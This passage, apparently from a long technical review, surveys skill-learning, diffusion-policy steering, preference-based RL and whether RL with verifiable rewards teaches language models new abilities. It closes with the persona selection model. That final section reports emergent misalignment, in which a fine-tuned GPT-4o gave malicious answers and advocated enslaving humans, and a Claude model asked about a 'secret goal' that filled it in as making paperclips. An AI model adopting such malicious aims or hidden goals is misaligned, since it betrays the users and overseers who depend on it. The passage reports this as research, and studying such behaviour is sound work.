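
| Policy | Time in room 1 | Time in room 2 | Time in room 3 | Divergence from the average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.31 |
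| B | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.31 |
| C | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.15 |

Skill learning keeps A and B and drops C. Using all three equally often would reduce the mutual information from 0.31 to 0.24, because C resembles the average too closely. If someone later rewards time spent in room 3, the best available skill spends 10 percent of its time there, compared with 30 percent for C.

Choosing the best skill is therefore suboptimal for many rewards. Including actions in the mutual information raises the limit to |S| × |A| skills, but in the paper's worked example with six corners, this still found only three, the same number as before. The authors knew of no practical algorithm that finds every corner.

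The exact limit matters little for a robot whose joint angles vary continuously, because it has far more than a small number of states. The number of skills that researchers choose to train, such as 20 or 50, is then more restrictive. But training still favors distinctive behavior over useful behavior, as with the ant's curves.

### A poor menu but a good starting point

The same paper also proves a result in favor of skill learning. Suppose an agent starts from some distribution over states and must adapt to a reward it did not know in advance. The paper defines the agent's loss as the reward it still misses after adapting plus the KL divergence between its new distribution and its starting one. The starting distribution that minimizes this loss under the worst possible reward is the average over the learned skills. An agent can start there by drawing a skill at random and running it.

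Although skill learning pushes skills apart, maximizing the mutual information is equivalent to placing their average so that the most distant policy is as close as possible, much as a town might site a fire station to be near its most remote house. In the three-room example, the missing policy, C, is only 0.15 from the average, while the learned skills, A and B, are both 0.31 away. An agent that first committed to A would be 0.48 from C, about three times as far as from the average. In general, skill learning never drops a policy that is farther from the average than the skills it keeps.

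So a behavior can be missing from a set of skills and still be easy to learn from them. But the proof assumes a kind of learning that no real agent can do. The agent changes its distribution over states in a single exact step, and the measure of how hard this is leaves out gathering experience and updating the network. Like the KL-penalty formula for language models, the proof also assumes that learning can use the reward of every state, even those the agent has not visited. If C requires an action that neither A nor B ever takes, a real agent must first try that action. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine call their own model of learning "somewhat unrealistic and idealized".

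### Combining skills and changing them

A controller can switch skills during an episode. In another DIAYN experiment, it chose a new skill every 100 steps for the ant and every 10 steps for the half-cheetah. The ant had to visit five waypoints in order and received a reward of 1 at each. No single skill did this, but a sequence of curves could, and the controller learned the task where standard methods did poorly. The half-cheetah likewise learned to jump over hurdles. With 50 skills and ten choices per episode, a controller can choose among nearly 10^17 sequences, so even a modest set of skills can produce a great deal of new behavior.

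Combining policies has limits too. In the three-room example, suppose the robot's only real decision is what to do in room 1, and policies A and B make different choices there. The robot will never spend more than 10 percent of its time in room 3, however often a controller switches between A and B.

People can influence which skills an agent learns. When the researchers gave the discriminator only the ant's center of mass, the agent had to learn skills that moved its body to different places, and the controller did better at reaching waypoints. This required knowing that position would matter for the task.

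The agent can also keep training a skill after choosing it. Eysenbach and colleagues took the best skill for each standard task and trained it further on that task's reward. All three robots learned faster than copies that started from random settings, even the ant, although none of its skills had scored better than doing nothing. The comparison did not count the time spent learning the skills.

The paper also suggested that people could teach an agent their preferences more efficiently by selecting among learned skills. A person who wanted the ant to run straight would have had only curves to choose from. The ant would keep walking in curves if the choice only set its skill label, but it might learn to straighten its path if the choice were the starting point for further training.

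### Steering a frozen robot policy

Robots can also learn skills from recorded behavior. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes methods such as SPiRL and OPAL, which learn a compact set of skills from demonstrations or other stored data and then use reinforcement learning to choose among them. In *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues found that many robot policies already have an input that reinforcement learning can use to make this choice.

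A diffusion policy learns to imitate human demonstrations. To produce an action, it draws a list of random numbers, called noise, and refines it into an action over several steps. With a common form of sampling, the same noise in the same situation always gives the same action. In a method called diffusion steering via reinforcement learning (DSRL), Wagenmaker and colleagues trained a small second network to choose the noise instead of drawing it at random. The original policy stays frozen, and the second network learns by reinforcement which noise leads to success. They keep the noise within a limited range because the frozen policy may behave unreliably on noise unlike what it was trained on.

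This is nearly pure selection, since the robot can only perform actions that the frozen policy produces from some noise. If the demonstrators always did the same thing in a given situation, most noise will lead to roughly the same action, leaving little to choose from.

On real robot arms, steering worked well with little practice:

| Task | Successes before steering | Successes after steering | Practice attempts |
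|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube in a bowl | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | about 40 |
| Turn on a toaster | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 80 |
| Put a spoon on a plate | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 65 |

The policy for the cube had learned from only ten demonstrations. Another algorithm, RLPD, used the same demonstrations to train a new policy, which failed all ten tests even when a person corrected it during practice. The toaster and spoon tasks used π₀, a general-purpose robot model with 3.3 billion parameters. In all three tasks, the frozen policy already succeeded some of the time, so steering only had to make success more reliable.

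Some of the simulated tasks began from a much lower level. Here the researchers trained both the frozen policy and the steering network on the same recorded data, with no new practice. The table gives scores out of 100 for six of the ten tasks:

| Simulated task | Frozen policy | Steered policy | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving one cube | 3 | 93 | 97 |
| Handling several objects in a scene | 0 | 88 | 76 |
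| Moving two cubes | 0 | 53 | 36 |
| 4×4 puzzle | 0 | 37 | 26 |
| 3×3 puzzle | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Giant maze for the ant | 0 | 0 | 27 |

The frozen policy did not necessarily lack the behavior it needed for the two tasks on which steering scored zero. Without steering, the policy also scored zero on tasks where steering later did very well, including a larger version of the same puzzle. A policy that often produces a good action may still almost never complete a long task by chance, and steering can pick the good action each time.

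The paper does not explain the two zeros. The frozen policy may have lacked some necessary action, or the steering network, which had to evaluate actions from recorded data alone, may have evaluated them incorrectly. Distinguishing these explanations would require checking whether any noise led the frozen policy to the right actions.

Wagenmaker and colleagues did study what makes a policy steerable, using a simulated task in which an arm moves a can. They varied three things:

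- **The size of the policy.** They could steer every size they tried. Two sizes performed almost identically before steering, but the larger one improved faster, perhaps because it had captured a wider range of behavior.
- **The skill of the demonstrators.** Steering did worse at first only with data from the least experienced operators, and it soon caught up, although the robot then took somewhat longer to complete the task.
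- **The length of training.** Training the policy for 3,000, 6,000 or 9,000 passes through the data made almost no difference, even though longer training might have been expected to narrow its behavior.

They concluded that steering works as long as the frozen policy shows some behavior that solves the task. It is less clear that more variety helps, since a policy trained on all the operators' data was no easier to steer than one trained on a single group's data. They warn that a policy trained on very narrow data might leave too few "options", and they have no way to predict how much a given policy can improve.

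*Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (Simsir and Oguz, 2026) keeps the method's random noise but adds a network trained to shift it slightly, with a limit on the average size of the shift. On a real robot arm, successes at moving a cube rose from 18 to 33 out of 40, and successes at hanging up a mug rose from 11 to 17 out of 20. The network had been trained only in simulation.

The limit is meant to preserve variety. In a simple test with four equally good goals, the frozen policy reached all four over different attempts, while DSRL soon went to the same one every time. With a small limit, the new method kept reaching several goals, but with a limit ten times as large it also settled on one. The paper describes steering as a form of mode selection, in which rewards concentrate the policy on a few of the behaviors it already had.

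They also report that DSRL can drift toward extreme noise that makes the frozen policy perform worse, though in that experiment they allowed far more extreme noise than Wagenmaker and colleagues recommend. In another experiment, they left the noise alone and adjusted the finished action. In principle this could produce movements that the frozen policy never would, but the agent still has to find better ones, and on a simulated walker this method improved performance much less than shifting the noise did.

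Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues (2026) retrain the whole policy in *OGPO*. They argue that steering learns quickly when the original policy covers the best actions well but struggles to explore new behavior. Their algorithm first trains a critic, a network that predicts how well an action will turn out, on everything the robot has experienced. It then generates many candidate actions for each recorded situation, scores them with the critic and adjusts the policy toward the better ones. This takes more computation, but the robot does not need to try every candidate. They report that the method brought poorly trained policies to nearly full success without keeping any expert demonstrations in the practice data, and that it did much better than steering. The candidates still come from the current policy, but because that policy changes, later rounds can include actions that were very unlikely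 at the start.

### How comparisons trained a backflip

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) predates all of this work and is the clearest counterexample to the idea that preferences can only select among existing behaviors. It describes teaching the one-legged hopper to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. The hopper started with an untrained network and saw no demonstration. People compared pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked better. The hopper learned from 900 of these comparisons, which took less than an hour. The half-cheetah learned to move forward on one leg in the same way, from 800 comparisons.

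The method was an early form of RLHF in which practice, comparisons and reward-model training happened at the same time. Several features made it much better suited to building new behavior than the tuning of the hypothetical flattering assistant.

**The robot could start with parts of a backflip.** An untrained hopper moves its joints more or less at random. It is very unlikely to do a backflip, but it can lean, jump or tip backward. Christiano and colleagues do not describe the intermediate stages, but raters could presumably prefer a clip with a little more backward rotation long before they saw a full flip. Small changes in the forces on a joint usually produce small changes in movement, so there were many intermediate steps to reward. Skinner's pigeons learned to peck a spot on the wall in a similar way.

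Raters judged short clips, which lasted 1.5 seconds in the robot tasks, and the reward model scored every moment within them, so the robot got credit for parts of a movement. Partial credit also helped in the racing game Enduro, where a player scores by passing other cars. A randomly acting agent rarely does this, and a standard algorithm that used the game's true score learned slowly. Raters tended to reward any progress toward passing a car, and the agent they trained did better. On the standard robot tasks, a reward model trained on 1,400 simulated comparisons slightly outperformed the true reward, perhaps because it also gave credit for behavior that usually leads to success.

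**Comparisons continued throughout training.** About a quarter of the comparisons for the robot tasks came from the untrained network, and the rest came from the robot's behavior as it improved. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, performance was poor because the reward model hadn't been trained on the behavior it later had to evaluate. In Pong, an agent trained with only these early comparisons sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly.

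**The hopping robot's training did not penalize total distance from its original policy.** The learning algorithm limited the size of each update but had no equivalent of the KL penalty used in language model tuning, which keeps a model close to its starting point. An untrained robot has no fluency or general knowledge to preserve. The researchers instead added a bonus for randomness in the robot's actions, so that it kept trying new movements as the predicted reward changed.

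**The robot practiced in simulation.** People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of its behavior, and the reward model scored the rest. The robot could make a huge number of attempts between one human judgment and the next. A real robot arm cannot practice on anything like that scale, because attempts take time and someone has to reset the scene.

Even with these advantages, the method sometimes failed. In the video game Q*bert, agents trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because the short clips were too confusing for raters to tell which showed better play.

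## Can reinforcement learning teach a language model something it could not do?

Tasks with answers that a program can check, such as math problems, are the clearest test of whether reinforcement learning can teach a model something new, because people can disagree about qualities like politeness. Researchers can measure how often a model succeeds, train it with a reward for succeeding, and measure again. Often, reinforcement learning only makes the model more reliable at what it could already do. It has also taught models to solve problems they had failed in a thousand attempts, although those models already had the component skills and could solve easier versions.

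Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A program usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. This stage includes no worked solutions, so the model can learn only from its own attempts.

The number of problems a model can solve depends on how many attempts it gets. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem in 5 percent of attempts has a pass@1 of 5 percent and a pass@64 of 96 percent. If training raises its pass@1 to 90 percent, the model has become far more reliable at a problem it could already solve.

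### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to compare models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of math problems, with 128 attempts at each, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than the trained version.

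The researchers also tracked a 7-billion-parameter model as it trained on competition problems. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved in training and on new problems from the same collection.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
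| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training can raise a model's average pass@1 while lowering its average pass@64. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 5 percent of attempts, and training raises the success rate to 90 percent on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. Average pass@1 rises from 5 to 45 percent, but average pass@64 falls from 96 to 50 percent.

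Results on individual problems were similar. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, a math competition, a base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model had not, but failed four that the base model had solved.

With many attempts, a model can also reach the right answer by luck, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems. The base model had solved each of 25 grade-school problems in fewer than 5 percent of attempts, and it had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The researchers may have been generous in judging validity, since one of the two competition solutions the paper prints as correct uses the right equation but gets two sums wrong by 100 each, and the errors cancel. Code rarely passes a full set of tests by luck, and the programming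 results followed the same pattern.

The evidence that training adds few new solutions is stronger than the evidence that it removes old ones. When Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, training changed pass@256 by about two points or less. The model trained with Reinforce++ scored about half a point higher than the base model on all three problem sets.

The training was also unlikely to reinforce very rare solutions because it drew only eight replies to each problem at a time. If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, a group of eight contains a success only about 3 percent of the time. Drawing 32 replies raised pass@128 slightly, but the base model still scored higher.

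The network was capable of learning more than RLVR taught it. Yue and colleagues tested a model of the same size that had learned to imitate reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The imitating model did much better than its base model, however many attempts each got. They conclude that current RLVR stays within the base model's abilities, but they leave open whether much more training would change this.

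### Which pretraining habits does training amplify?

The Qwen models in many of these experiments were trained on undisclosed data, so nobody outside the company can say exactly what they had already learned before the experiments. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by training their own models from scratch, with 150 million or 1 billion parameters. The pretraining data included up to three collections of solved math problems, each with a recognizable format. The solutions in TinyGSM are short Python programs, those in OpenMathInstruct1 use code in a different style, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary language. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to grade-school math problems and tracked which format the models used.

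The models typically settled on a single format within one pass through the problems, though not always the one they had used most. One small model started with 62 percent of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28 percent in the TinyGSM style, but ended up writing almost only TinyGSM programs, which were more accurate.

The model didn't always settle on the most accurate format either. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model started with similar shares and its TinyGSM programs were again more accurate, but it settled on OpenMathInstruct1 and its accuracy fell. A larger model, trained on all three collections, settled on ordinary language even though that had been its rarest format. Evidently, starting frequency and average reward are not enough to predict which behavior training will amplify.

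The small model that began with all three formats solved fewer problems in 64 attempts (pass@64) by the end of training. A KL penalty ten times as strong preserved some of the other formats and kept pass@64 steady, with nearly the same accuracy on single attempts. In a test by Yue and colleagues, however, pass@128 was much lower with a KL penalty than without one. The penalty's effect on variety seems to depend on the setup.

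Reinforcement learning improved more than the choice of format. A model pretrained on TinyGSM alone had only one format to use, and it still became more accurate. Training on grade-school problems also improved results on harder problems from other collections.

### Random rewards can raise scores

If training mostly brings out habits a model already has, even meaningless feedback might bring them out. Clay and colleagues cite Shao and colleagues (2025), who found that random or incorrect rewards could raise the math scores of Qwen models. Qwen2.5-Math also used code more often in its reasoning as its scores rose. Other model families did not consistently benefit.

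Clay and colleagues repeated part of this experiment, drawing each reward at random between 0 and 1. With only 100 math problems as prompts, Qwen2.5-Math-7B again improved. With 10,000 varied prompts from real conversations, it barely improved on one math test and got worse on another.

They suggest that random rewards go most often to the replies a model already gives most often. Training repeatedly on a few problems then makes the model more certain of the answers it already favored, which helps if those answers are right. With a wide range of prompts, random rewards reinforce all kinds of replies and weaken what the model has learned.

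Their results for another model, OLMo 3, fit this account less well. After training with random rewards on 100 math problems, an instruction-trained version fell from 86 percent to about 32 percent on a test of grade-school math, while its general knowledge and ability to follow instructions barely changed. The initial score of 86 percent suggests that the model's most likely answers were mostly right, so reinforcing them should have done little harm. The training problems may have been harder than the test, in which case training could have reinforced mostly wrong answers.

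A higher score after training is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward, at least in models like Qwen. Training a second copy on random rewards provides a baseline.

### Learning to combine known functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment in which they knew exactly which skills a model had. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of text, for example by putting marks around each letter or deleting repeated letters. They gave each function a meaningless name, such as func_16.

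Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned to predict what each function does individually. It wrote solutions with the definitions in view, then trained on the correct ones with the definitions removed. In a second stage, the researchers trained copies of the model in different ways, then tested them on nested functions, such as func_16 applied to the output of func_15. Every copy had learned the tested functions individually in the first stage, but none had practiced with them in the second.

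| Second stage of training | Two nested functions | Three nested functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Imitating its own correct solutions to pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The model trained by reinforcement learning on pairs also solved about 15 percent of problems with four functions, up from 1 percent. On problems with five nested functions, a copy trained on both single functions and pairs led the starting model by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024 attempts. But on problems with one or two functions, the lead shrank with more attempts, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier tests found no new abilities partly because they used problems that base models could already solve.

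The mistakes changed too. On problems with three functions, the starting model failed more than half the time by ignoring the nesting altogether. After reinforcement learning on pairs, it never did this, and most of its remaining errors came from misapplying a single function.

The habit of combining steps also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that knew the basics of Countdown solved about 17 percent of puzzles with three numbers. After reinforcement learning on nested string functions, with no further practice at Countdown, it solved 35 percent. A model that had the same string training but did not know the basics of Countdown failed completely.

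The starting model could already solve many of the two-function problems given enough attempts, so reinforcement learning still had correct solutions to reward. On those problems, training selected among solutions the model could already produce. But the selected solutions shared a method that also worked on longer problems, which the model had almost never solved. Selecting solutions to easy problems can therefore teach a model to solve harder ones.

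A similar approach works on ordinary math problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two problems so that the answer to one becomes a number in the other. It reports that, compared with reinforcement learning on single problems only, training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40 to 69 percent in a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58 to 78 percent in one with 30 billion.

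A problem's structure, as well as its length, affects how hard it is for a model to learn. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown and found that the models learned to split a puzzle into two balanced halves before they learned long nested solutions. The models still struggled when most of the nesting was on the right, as in a − (b × (c + d)).

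### When training finds no new strategy

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which methods a model had seen for solving a type of arithmetic problem. The problems used a number system with 11 elements, written in unfamiliar symbols. In an evaluation problem, the model is given a starting number and applies a series of operations to it. In an inversion problem, it is given the result and must find the starting number.

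The researchers taught copies of a small Qwen model to reason forward, by applying the operations in order, or backward, by undoing them. Either method can solve either type of problem, but forward reasoning suits evaluation and backward reasoning suits inversion. They trained a third copy on both methods, assigned at random. Reinforcement learning then used longer problems, with six to nine operations instead of two to five. The table shows the percentage solved before and after reinforcement learning.

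| Methods demonstrated | Evaluation problems | Inversion problems |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1 → 99.3 | 10.7 → 11.0 |
| Backward only | 11.9 → 11.6 | 38.9 → 96.0 |
| Both | 64.3 → 97.1 | 27.1 → 94.1 |

The copy that had seen both methods learned within about 40 training steps which one to use for each type of problem. The other copies never developed the missing method, and they stayed close to the 9 percent expected from guessing on the type of problem that needed it. Reinforcement learning greatly improved a method the model already had: the backward-only copy went from 39 to 96 percent on inversion problems. This improvement required training on harder problems. When the training problems were as short as the demonstrations, both single-method copies became slightly worse on longer ones.

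Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn to chain problems together. A copy whose demonstrations included two-part chains improved substantially when it was then trained with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. A copy that could solve the individual parts but had never been shown a chain did not improve. They acknowledge that this is in tension with the results on string functions.

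The problems used for training may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues rewarded their model for solving two-function problems, which it could sometimes do, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with problems that had at least three parts. A model that never solves such a problem gets no useful reward.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a similar example with chains of four string functions. With reinforcement learning alone, the model's accuracy stayed below 3 percent. After supervised training on combinations brought accuracy to about 40 percent, reinforcement learning raised it to about 50 percent, using half as much training data.

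Other experiments had mixed results on whether practicing skills separately is enough for a model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained on two math skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model trained on six separate skills for programming simulations of moving objects solved 60 to 70 percent of problems that combined two of them in new ways, up from almost none. Both papers found that models struggled when a problem required a fundamentally different kind of solution.

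### Shortcuts that the starting model did not find

Llama had been trained on a vast amount of text before Yuan and colleagues used it, so it may already have known a good deal about nesting functions. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, removed that uncertainty by training a small model from scratch on invented rules for rewriting strings. One rule, for example, lets the model shorten "dff" to "b". They pretrained the model on long sequences of steps, each applying one rule to lengthen or shorten a string.

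The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for reducing a string to a particular letter within 256 tokens. Some problems were short enough to solve one rule at a time, but others took too many steps and required shortcuts. The researchers tested 16 problems at each of five levels of difficulty. The starting model solved 10 of the 16 easiest problems at least once in 1,024 attempts, but none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at these two levels within 16 attempts.

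Since the researchers knew every rule, they could check how the model did this. It learned many shortcuts that combine rules into a single step, and it reused them across problems. For example, if "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" can become "a" in one step. The model also learned to apply two unrelated rules at once. Most steps early in training used a single rule, and combined steps outnumbered them only after about 12,500 iterations, so a short training run could have missed the change.

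Training the model to imitate its own successful solutions improved it faster at first, but the gains then leveled off. A solution can reach the right answer despite an invalid step, and imitation trains the model to repeat that step too. The reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, also uses failed attempts, making steps that are more common in failures less likely.

Knowing each rule was not enough, because it also mattered how often the model had seen the rules used together in pretraining. Models that had often seen several shortening steps in a row later learned more shortcuts. When two models had seen the same number of shortening steps overall, the one that had seen fewer in a row did not develop shortcuts to the same extent.

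Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when they used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3-4B, a language model, to simplify logical circuits. Before training, it solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit within its token limit, but it rarely solved larger ones even in 1,024 attempts. Afterward, with 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty. It also correctly used a shortcut in 7 of the 9 circuits that allowed it, although training had never required the shortcut.

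These models did learn procedures they had almost never produced before. But the problems had been out of reach largely because of the token limit. With a higher limit, the old step-by-step method could in principle have solved them. The training also included many easier problems. In the string experiment, 60 percent of the training problems were short enough to solve one rule at a time.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that selection and discovery happened together in chess. The researchers trained models on human games, then on examples of reasoning about possible moves, and finally by reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it played every move of the solution. Because a chess position has a limited number of legal moves, the researchers could estimate how likely the model was to play each one.

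On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5 percent probability into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already favored. These effects partly offset each other, which may be why the larger models improved on single attempts but hardly at all when given 16. The promoted moves were not necessarily very rare before training, since a move with a probability of 4 percent would appear at least once in 64 attempts about 93 percent of the time.

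Better pretraining led to better results after reinforcement learning, and models that had seen more games also improved faster. Bansal and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning that begins during pretraining, but Shen and colleagues found that starting too early, from a weak chess model, brought limited gains.

### A movie quote and a competition problem

Clay and colleagues tested the effect of starting probability most directly. They tried to make four Qwen models produce the line from *Forrest Gump* that compares life to a box of chocolates. The sparse reward required the exact line and penalized long replies, so a model could not increase its reward by rambling.

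They used three versions of each model: the original, one with extra training on the quote, and one trained to avoid it. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 attempts in which the first two produced the quote, before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Original version | Version trained on the quote |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52 → 99.9 | 28.75 → 99.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 → 10.0 | 14.04 → 98.7 |
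| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31 → 0.71 | 7.96 → 92.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 → 0.00 | 42.8 → 100.0 |

All four models trained to avoid the quote stayed at zero. The original Qwen3-8B also stayed at zero, despite being the largest of the four, because it never produced the quote. Once extra training had made the quote common, the same model reached 100 percent. The paper describes the original Qwen3-1.7B as having "failed entirely", but its rate rose about twentyfold, to 10 percent. It is unclear whether it would have kept improving with more training.

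A dense reward raised Qwen3-1.7B's success rate to nearly 50 percent. This reward measured how many single-character changes would turn the reply into the quote, so a near miss scored better than an unrelated sentence. But for versions that already produced the quote often, the dense reward worked less well than the sparse one, probably because it gave too much credit for replies that were only close.

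The second experiment used the competition problem described earlier, which comes from the 2025 AIME and asks how many pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy

> 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), so one of the two factors must be zero. The first factor gives 67 pairs and the second gives 51. Both counts include the pair (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1, or 117.

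Another language model assigned the dense reward by checking the reasoning for five parts of the known solution, and the credit grew steeply with each part. Clay and colleagues again used three versions of a model, this time Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and sampled 128 attempts from each.

| Version | Before | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the correct answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
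| Original | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained away from the correct answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach a model behaviors that it almost never produced. The original model improved substantially, but it had already solved the problem in 5 of 128 attempts. At that rate, 64 attempts would include at least one correct solution about 92 percent of the time. In the quote experiment, Qwen3-1.7B also produced the line about once in 200 attempts before it was trained with dense reward.

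The version that started at zero never reached the answer, but it was an unusually hard case because the researchers had trained it against the answer. The result leaves open whether dense reward could help a model that had simply never learned the solution.

The people who designed the dense reward had to know the solution, so they could have demonstrated it instead. The version trained on the correct answer reached 86 percent with sparse reward. The experiment used the same problem for training and testing, so it does not show that the model got better at similar problems.

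Coverage makes learning possible, but how quickly a model learns depends on the task and the training setup as well as its starting probability of success. With sparse reward, Qwen2-7B went from 3.5 percent to nearly 100 percent on the quote, while the model solving the math problem began at 3.9 percent and stalled near 10 percent.

### Why the experiments reach different conclusions

The two sides often measure success on different problems. Yue et al. trained a model on competition problems and tested it on similar ones, about two thirds of which the base model could already solve in 256 attempts. Yuan et al. and Abdulsalam et al. included easier problems in training and tested their models on harder ones. A model needs some successes on the training problems, but not on the problems it will face later, so selecting among its solutions to the training problems can build an ability to solve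 the later ones.

That kind of progress requires a model to have the right component skills already. String training helped with Countdown only when the model knew the basics of Countdown, and a model that had learned only backward reasoning never developed forward reasoning. Qu reports that Qin and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning mainly made models more reliable at carrying out solutions they already knew, while poor planning limited them on new problems. Missing skills may also explain some of the failures to combine math techniques, since a model can know two techniques without knowing when to switch between them.

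Dense reward can help when complete successes are rare. A series of gradually harder problems can help in much the same way, even when the reward for each problem is sparse. For example, solving a problem with two nested functions is partial progress toward solving one with five. Both methods require developers to know enough about the task to identify useful intermediate steps, and the model must sometimes complete those steps.

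The invented company could apply this if its assistant already corrected users politely in some situations, such as when they misspelled a name. Rewarding those corrections might make polite corrections more common in harder cases, including bad investment advice. But no program can check tact as easily as a sum, and these experiments do not show whether social behavior also generalizes from easy cases to hard ones.

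## Does post-training pick an assistant from characters learned in pretraining?

If training changes the character an assistant plays, and not only its replies to one kind of question, then an assistant that learns to correct a misspelled name politely might also become more polite about bad investment advice. Many researchers think this is roughly what happens. In their view, pretraining teaches a language model to imitate many characters, and *post-training*, all the training that follows, mostly determines which of them answers the user. Experiments in which narrow training changed a model's behavior on unrelated subjects fit this view well, but it is unclear whether a character accounts for everything an assistant does.

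### The persona selection model

To predict text about people, a base model has to keep track of what those people want and know. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. In the continuation written by the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, David writes a lukewarm reference. A *persona* is a character, with traits and aims, that a model can simulate in this way.

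Marks, Lindsey and Olah work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Their theory has two parts:

1. During pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many personas, based on real people, fictional characters, and real and imaginary AI systems.
2. Post-training refines the model's picture of one persona, which they call the Assistant. Users of an AI assistant are mainly interacting with that persona.

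Although the theory is named for selection, it also claims that post-training can adjust the Assistant's personality, beliefs and goals, and add abilities. For example, no character in the pretraining data knew the special format Claude uses to call outside tools. According to the theory, post-training teaches the model that the Assistant knows it. The finished assistant therefore didn't have to exist before post-training, as long as there was a similar character to start from.

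Marks and colleagues don't claim the idea is new. Andreas (2022) described language models as models of agents, the pseudonymous writer janus (2022) described them as simulators, and Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) described the models' conversations as role play.

Some odd behavior is hard to explain unless the assistant draws on characters learned in pretraining. Anthropic researchers asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and they started its private reasoning for it with a line about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model filled in the goal as making paperclips. An AI obsessed with paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and Claude's post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded such a goal.

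### Training as evidence about a character

The theory predicts that when training rewards or demonstrates a particular reply to an input, the Assistant will become more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that input. This change should also appear in situations that have nothing to do with the example.

Betley and colleagues (2025) had already *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, meaning that they trained it further on a small, specialized dataset. The dataset contained 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security hole. The resulting model gave malicious answers to unrelated questions and sometimes advocated enslaving humans. This spread from insecure code to broadly malicious behavior is called *emergent misalignment*.

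A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the rule applies. Suppose a model initially assigns a probability close to 1 to the Assistant being honest and competent, and a small probability to its being careless or malicious.

| Character | Starting probability | Chance of writing insecure code unasked | After one example | After two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and competent | 98% | 1% | 57% | 3% |
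| Careless | 1.5% | 30% | 26% | 42% |
| Malicious | 0.5% | 60% | 17% | 55% |

This is the same Bayesian updating that describes tuning under a KL penalty, applied to characters instead of replies. The malicious character was the least likely at the start, but its probability rises the most because it is the most likely to write such code. Its other habits become more likely too, which would explain why a model trained only on code starts giving sinister answers about world government.

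Now suppose the user had explicitly asked for insecure code, and all three characters would supply it 90 percent of the time. The example is then no evidence of which character is replying, so the probabilities don't change.

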